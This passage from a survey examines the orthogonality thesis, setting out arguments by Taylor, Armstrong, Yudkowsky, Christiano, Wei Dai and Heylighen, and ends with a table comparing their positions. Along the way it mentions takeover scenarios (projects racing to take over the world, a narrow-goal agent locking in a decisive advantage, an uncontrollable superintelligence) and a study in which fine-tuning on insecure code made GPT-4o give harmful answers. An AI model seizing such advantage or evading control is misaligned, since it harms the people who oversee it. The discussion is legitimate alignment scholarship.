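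The equal-capability claim might be slightly false with little practical effect. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons. A project that is 5% less productive than its rival still wins about 48% of the time, while one that is half as productive wins about 24% of the time. Nobody has measured how large the gap in capability would be.

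### Neither independent nor convergent

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) rejects both Yudkowsky's strong claim and the opposite idea that all goals converge as intelligence increases. In Taylor's view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. Some parts, which Taylor calls "oblique", change as the agent gets more intelligent but don't end up the same in every agent.

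What an agent values isn't independent of how intelligent it is. One reason is that a weak agent can't maximise expected utility in a complicated world, because the calculation is intractable, and its preferences may be inconsistent. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, someone can repeatedly charge it a small fee to swap one fruit for another. More intelligent agents tend to lose such preferences. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article replied that ruling out circular preferences changes little, because a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI could both still exist.

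Taylor also points out that one can trade beliefs against values without changing what an agent does. In the two-button example, an agent gives the two possible programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing left pays 1 under the likelier program and pressing right pays 3 under the other, so the expected values are 0.8 and 0.6. Now take an agent that considers both programs equally likely, but cares 1.6 times as much about rewards under the first program and 0.4 times as much about those under the second. Its expected values are

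$$0.5\cdot1.6\cdot1=0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\cdot0.4\cdot3=0.6.$$

The two agents will make the same choices, even as new evidence comes in. If intelligence changes beliefs, and nobody can distinguish beliefs from values by observing behaviour, it is hard to say that intelligence leaves values unchanged. Taylor considers this a weaker argument than the one about inconsistent preferences. A programmer who writes the utility function and the prior separately knows which is which, but the ambiguity is more serious in a trained network, where nobody wrote them separately.

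Taylor models bounded reasoning with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a betting market among programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, so agents could differ permanently. But these probabilities also change along the way, as the market makes them more consistent with those of other statements. If the agent's utilities are terms in the same mathematical theory, its judgments about which outcomes are better will change too. A defender of Yudkowsky's view could answer that the agent is only working out what its goal implies, and that this work is part of the goal's difficulty.

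That answer works less well when the agent's concepts change. A goal depends on some picture of what exists, and a more intelligent agent may replace that picture. "Paperclip" is a useful category at a human scale, but a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics would need a rule for which arrangements of matter still count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating the old goal. AIXI and MC-AIXI avoid this problem because their goals refer to percepts, and a reward bit stays the same whatever the agent learns. The drawback is that their goals are then about a signal rather than about objects such as paperclips.

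Taylor also argues that some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others. If the strong claim were true, an agent's program should be roughly as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. But a goal that reuses concepts the mind already has needs less code. FB agents are a practical example, because they can express "stay in the left half" with their existing features but not "stay on odd cells". Extra code isn't necessarily a serious handicap, though. A goal that needs 8,000 more bits because it doesn't fit the mind's concepts takes up one more kilobyte of storage. The extra length makes the agent far less likely to turn up in a random search through programs, but it needn't make the finished agent slower.

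Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", or almost convergent, but admits that it's unclear what question this answers. None of the arguments supports a number. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai replies that AI alignment remains as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some are good by human standards.

### What it costs to keep the goal separate

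*Orthogonality is expensive* accepts that people could design an AI for any goal, and asks whether a running AI can switch between arbitrary goals. A planner with a separate world model and reward function can, but it has to simulate possible futures before every action. MC-AIXI needed 25,000 simulations for each action in Tiger. Training a policy that goes straight from observations to actions takes much less computation, but the policy suits one reward function and may be very bad for another. If the reward also determines what the agent learns about the world, the agent may never learn what it would need to know for a different goal.

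The essay concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off and shouldn't be the default expectation. Several readers gave the usual reply that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Read that way, the thesis is compatible with the essay's conclusion, but it doesn't predict that real AI systems will have goals that are easy to replace.

The results on trained agents suggest that the drawbacks of making an agent flexible can be modest, as long as its designers have a fair idea of what people will ask it to do. Reward-free exploration requires extra data, but most of it is unnecessary if the designers can list the possible rewards in advance. The humanoid agents of Tirinzoni and colleagues accepted new rewards within seconds, though they scored lower than specialist agents.

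*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a more general reason why a new goal takes more work. Capable systems reuse the products of earlier work, such as a chess engine's tables of solved endgames, and how useful these products are depends on the agent's goal. The tables would have to be computed again for the engine to play losing chess. Sunehag distinguishes "grasp", which is how well a system can perform with various amounts of work and a fixed allowance of extra information, from "grind", which is success that takes a lot of work. An agent whose goal changes may still succeed, but with much more grind.

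### Construction and competition

Even if an agent is possible, there may be no way for anyone to build it. This objection came up in the discussion of Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). The post argues that if every superintelligence inevitably adopted the true morality, its creators could not prevent this, so nobody could control it. Yudkowsky added that, on the view of the orthogonality thesis's critics, it is mysteriously impossible to build a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them by any criterion except one.

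Wei Dai replied that this is less implausible if the only practical ways to build a superintelligence severely limit its goals. For example, every attempt to build a general planner might fail to compete with humans, so that people have to evolve a superintelligence, or upload the smartest humans and let them modify themselves. Dai suggested that defenders of the orthogonality thesis might be talking only about theoretical possibility, but wondered whom they were arguing against, since Dai knew of no AI researcher who thought that goals would be limited even with unlimited computing power.

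Armstrong's later paper answers part of this by arguing that people who built a human-level AI would have many ways to extend its range of goals. Yudkowsky separates the thesis from the further claim that people have at least one feasible way to build advanced agents with any goal they choose. Existing methods don't settle whether that further claim is true. FB agents and language models can be given a wide range of goals, but both do best on goals that fit their training.

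*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that advocates of work on AI risk slide from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely. Armstrong says explicitly that the thesis is about which agents can exist, and that it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning about what can happen, which leaves open how likely it is.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that competition makes some goals unlikely. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its picture of the world changes, and must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, so it may lose to rivals that directly pursue greater intelligence and influence.

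Yudkowsky's standard answer is that a paperclip maximiser can also do research and gather resources, because both lead to more paperclips. According to the essay, this doesn't show that the two kinds of agent are equally fit. The outcome then depends on how large the handicap is and how long the competition lasts. If two kinds of agent start in equal numbers and one grows 5% more slowly, it will have doubled 95 times when the other has doubled 100 times, and will be outnumbered 32 to 1. In a single race of the kind Christiano describes, a handicap of that size hardly matters.

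The essay calls lock-in the strongest objection to its view. An agent with a narrow goal might gain a decisive advantage early and then prevent all further competition. The essay answers that staying in control forever would take a great deal of intelligence, but this doesn't show the agent would have to give up its goal. A reader also points out that ants are enormously successful without being intelligent, because they are well suited to their environments. The essay offers no measurements, but it says what would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets while their concepts change.

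### Values that evolved as filters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence can't work without values. Evolution has given animals a taste that rejects most poisonous food, so an animal spits out a bitter berry without first calculating the chance of dying from poison. Heylighen thinks such values also direct attention, so that an animal notices dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the rest.

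Without such a filter, an agent would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly $4\times10^{88}$ possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{2000}$ possible versions. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could maximise a realistic utility function. Language models avoid the problem by continuing a text in ways that people would find plausible, and people's texts contain their values along with their knowledge. Heylighen therefore expects that a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose people as raw material.

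A bounded agent can't search every possible future, but it doesn't need to. MC-AIXI sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible futures in Pac-Man and still learned to find food and avoid ghosts, while its goal remained a separate sum of rewards. In a larger world, an agent would need a much better way to select which actions to consider, and it could learn one by finding out which actions usually help with its own goal. An agent that makes paperclips would learn to focus on wire and machinery. It wouldn't need to learn anything about human welfare to do this, unless it learned what to consider from people who care about that.

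Language models do learn from such people, so Heylighen's argument is stronger for them. But the values they learn can change without a matching loss of knowledge. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Changing one behaviour affected many others, which fits Heylighen's view that a model's values are tied together. However, the harmful answers are evidence against the expectation that unethical answers are practically impossible for a model trained on human text.

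Human variety is also a problem for Heylighen's argument. Evolution produced human brains by selecting for reproduction, yet people with much the same kind of brain devote themselves to religion, mathematics or crime. Armstrong uses this variety to argue that human-level AI could have at least as many goals. Heylighen could reply that each of these people still has many other values, and that the mixture keeps them flexible. His argument would then apply mainly to agents with a single rigid goal, which he expects to be confined to narrow tasks. Chess programs fit that description, but nobody has shown that an agent with one goal couldn't learn to handle a wide range of situations while pursuing it.

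### Which claim each position disputes

| Position | A capable agent exists for each tractable goal | Capability is equal across goals | Replacing the goal costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* | Implies a best program for each goal, which may not be capable | Makes no such claim | Makes no such claim |
| Armstrong | Defends it for goals of feasible complexity | Doesn't need it | Doesn't claim it |
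| Yudkowsky | Defends it | Defends it in one sense: wanting a goal is no handicap compared with being paid to pursue it | Doesn't claim it |
| Christiano | Thinks it probable for unbounded agents | Doubts that anyone can be confident of it | Doesn't discuss it |
| Taylor | Doubts it for some goals | Disputes it | Disputes that goals are separate enough |
| *Orthogonality is expensive* | Accepts it | Doesn't discuss it directly | Disputes it |
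| Wei Dai's comment | Accepts it in theory, but asks whether people could build the agent | Doesn't discuss it | Doesn't discuss it |
| *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* | Accepts it | Disputes it for agents that compete | Doesn't discuss it directly |
| Heylighen | Disputes it for agents with a single fixed goal in a complex world | Disputes it | Implies that a new goal would also need new filters |
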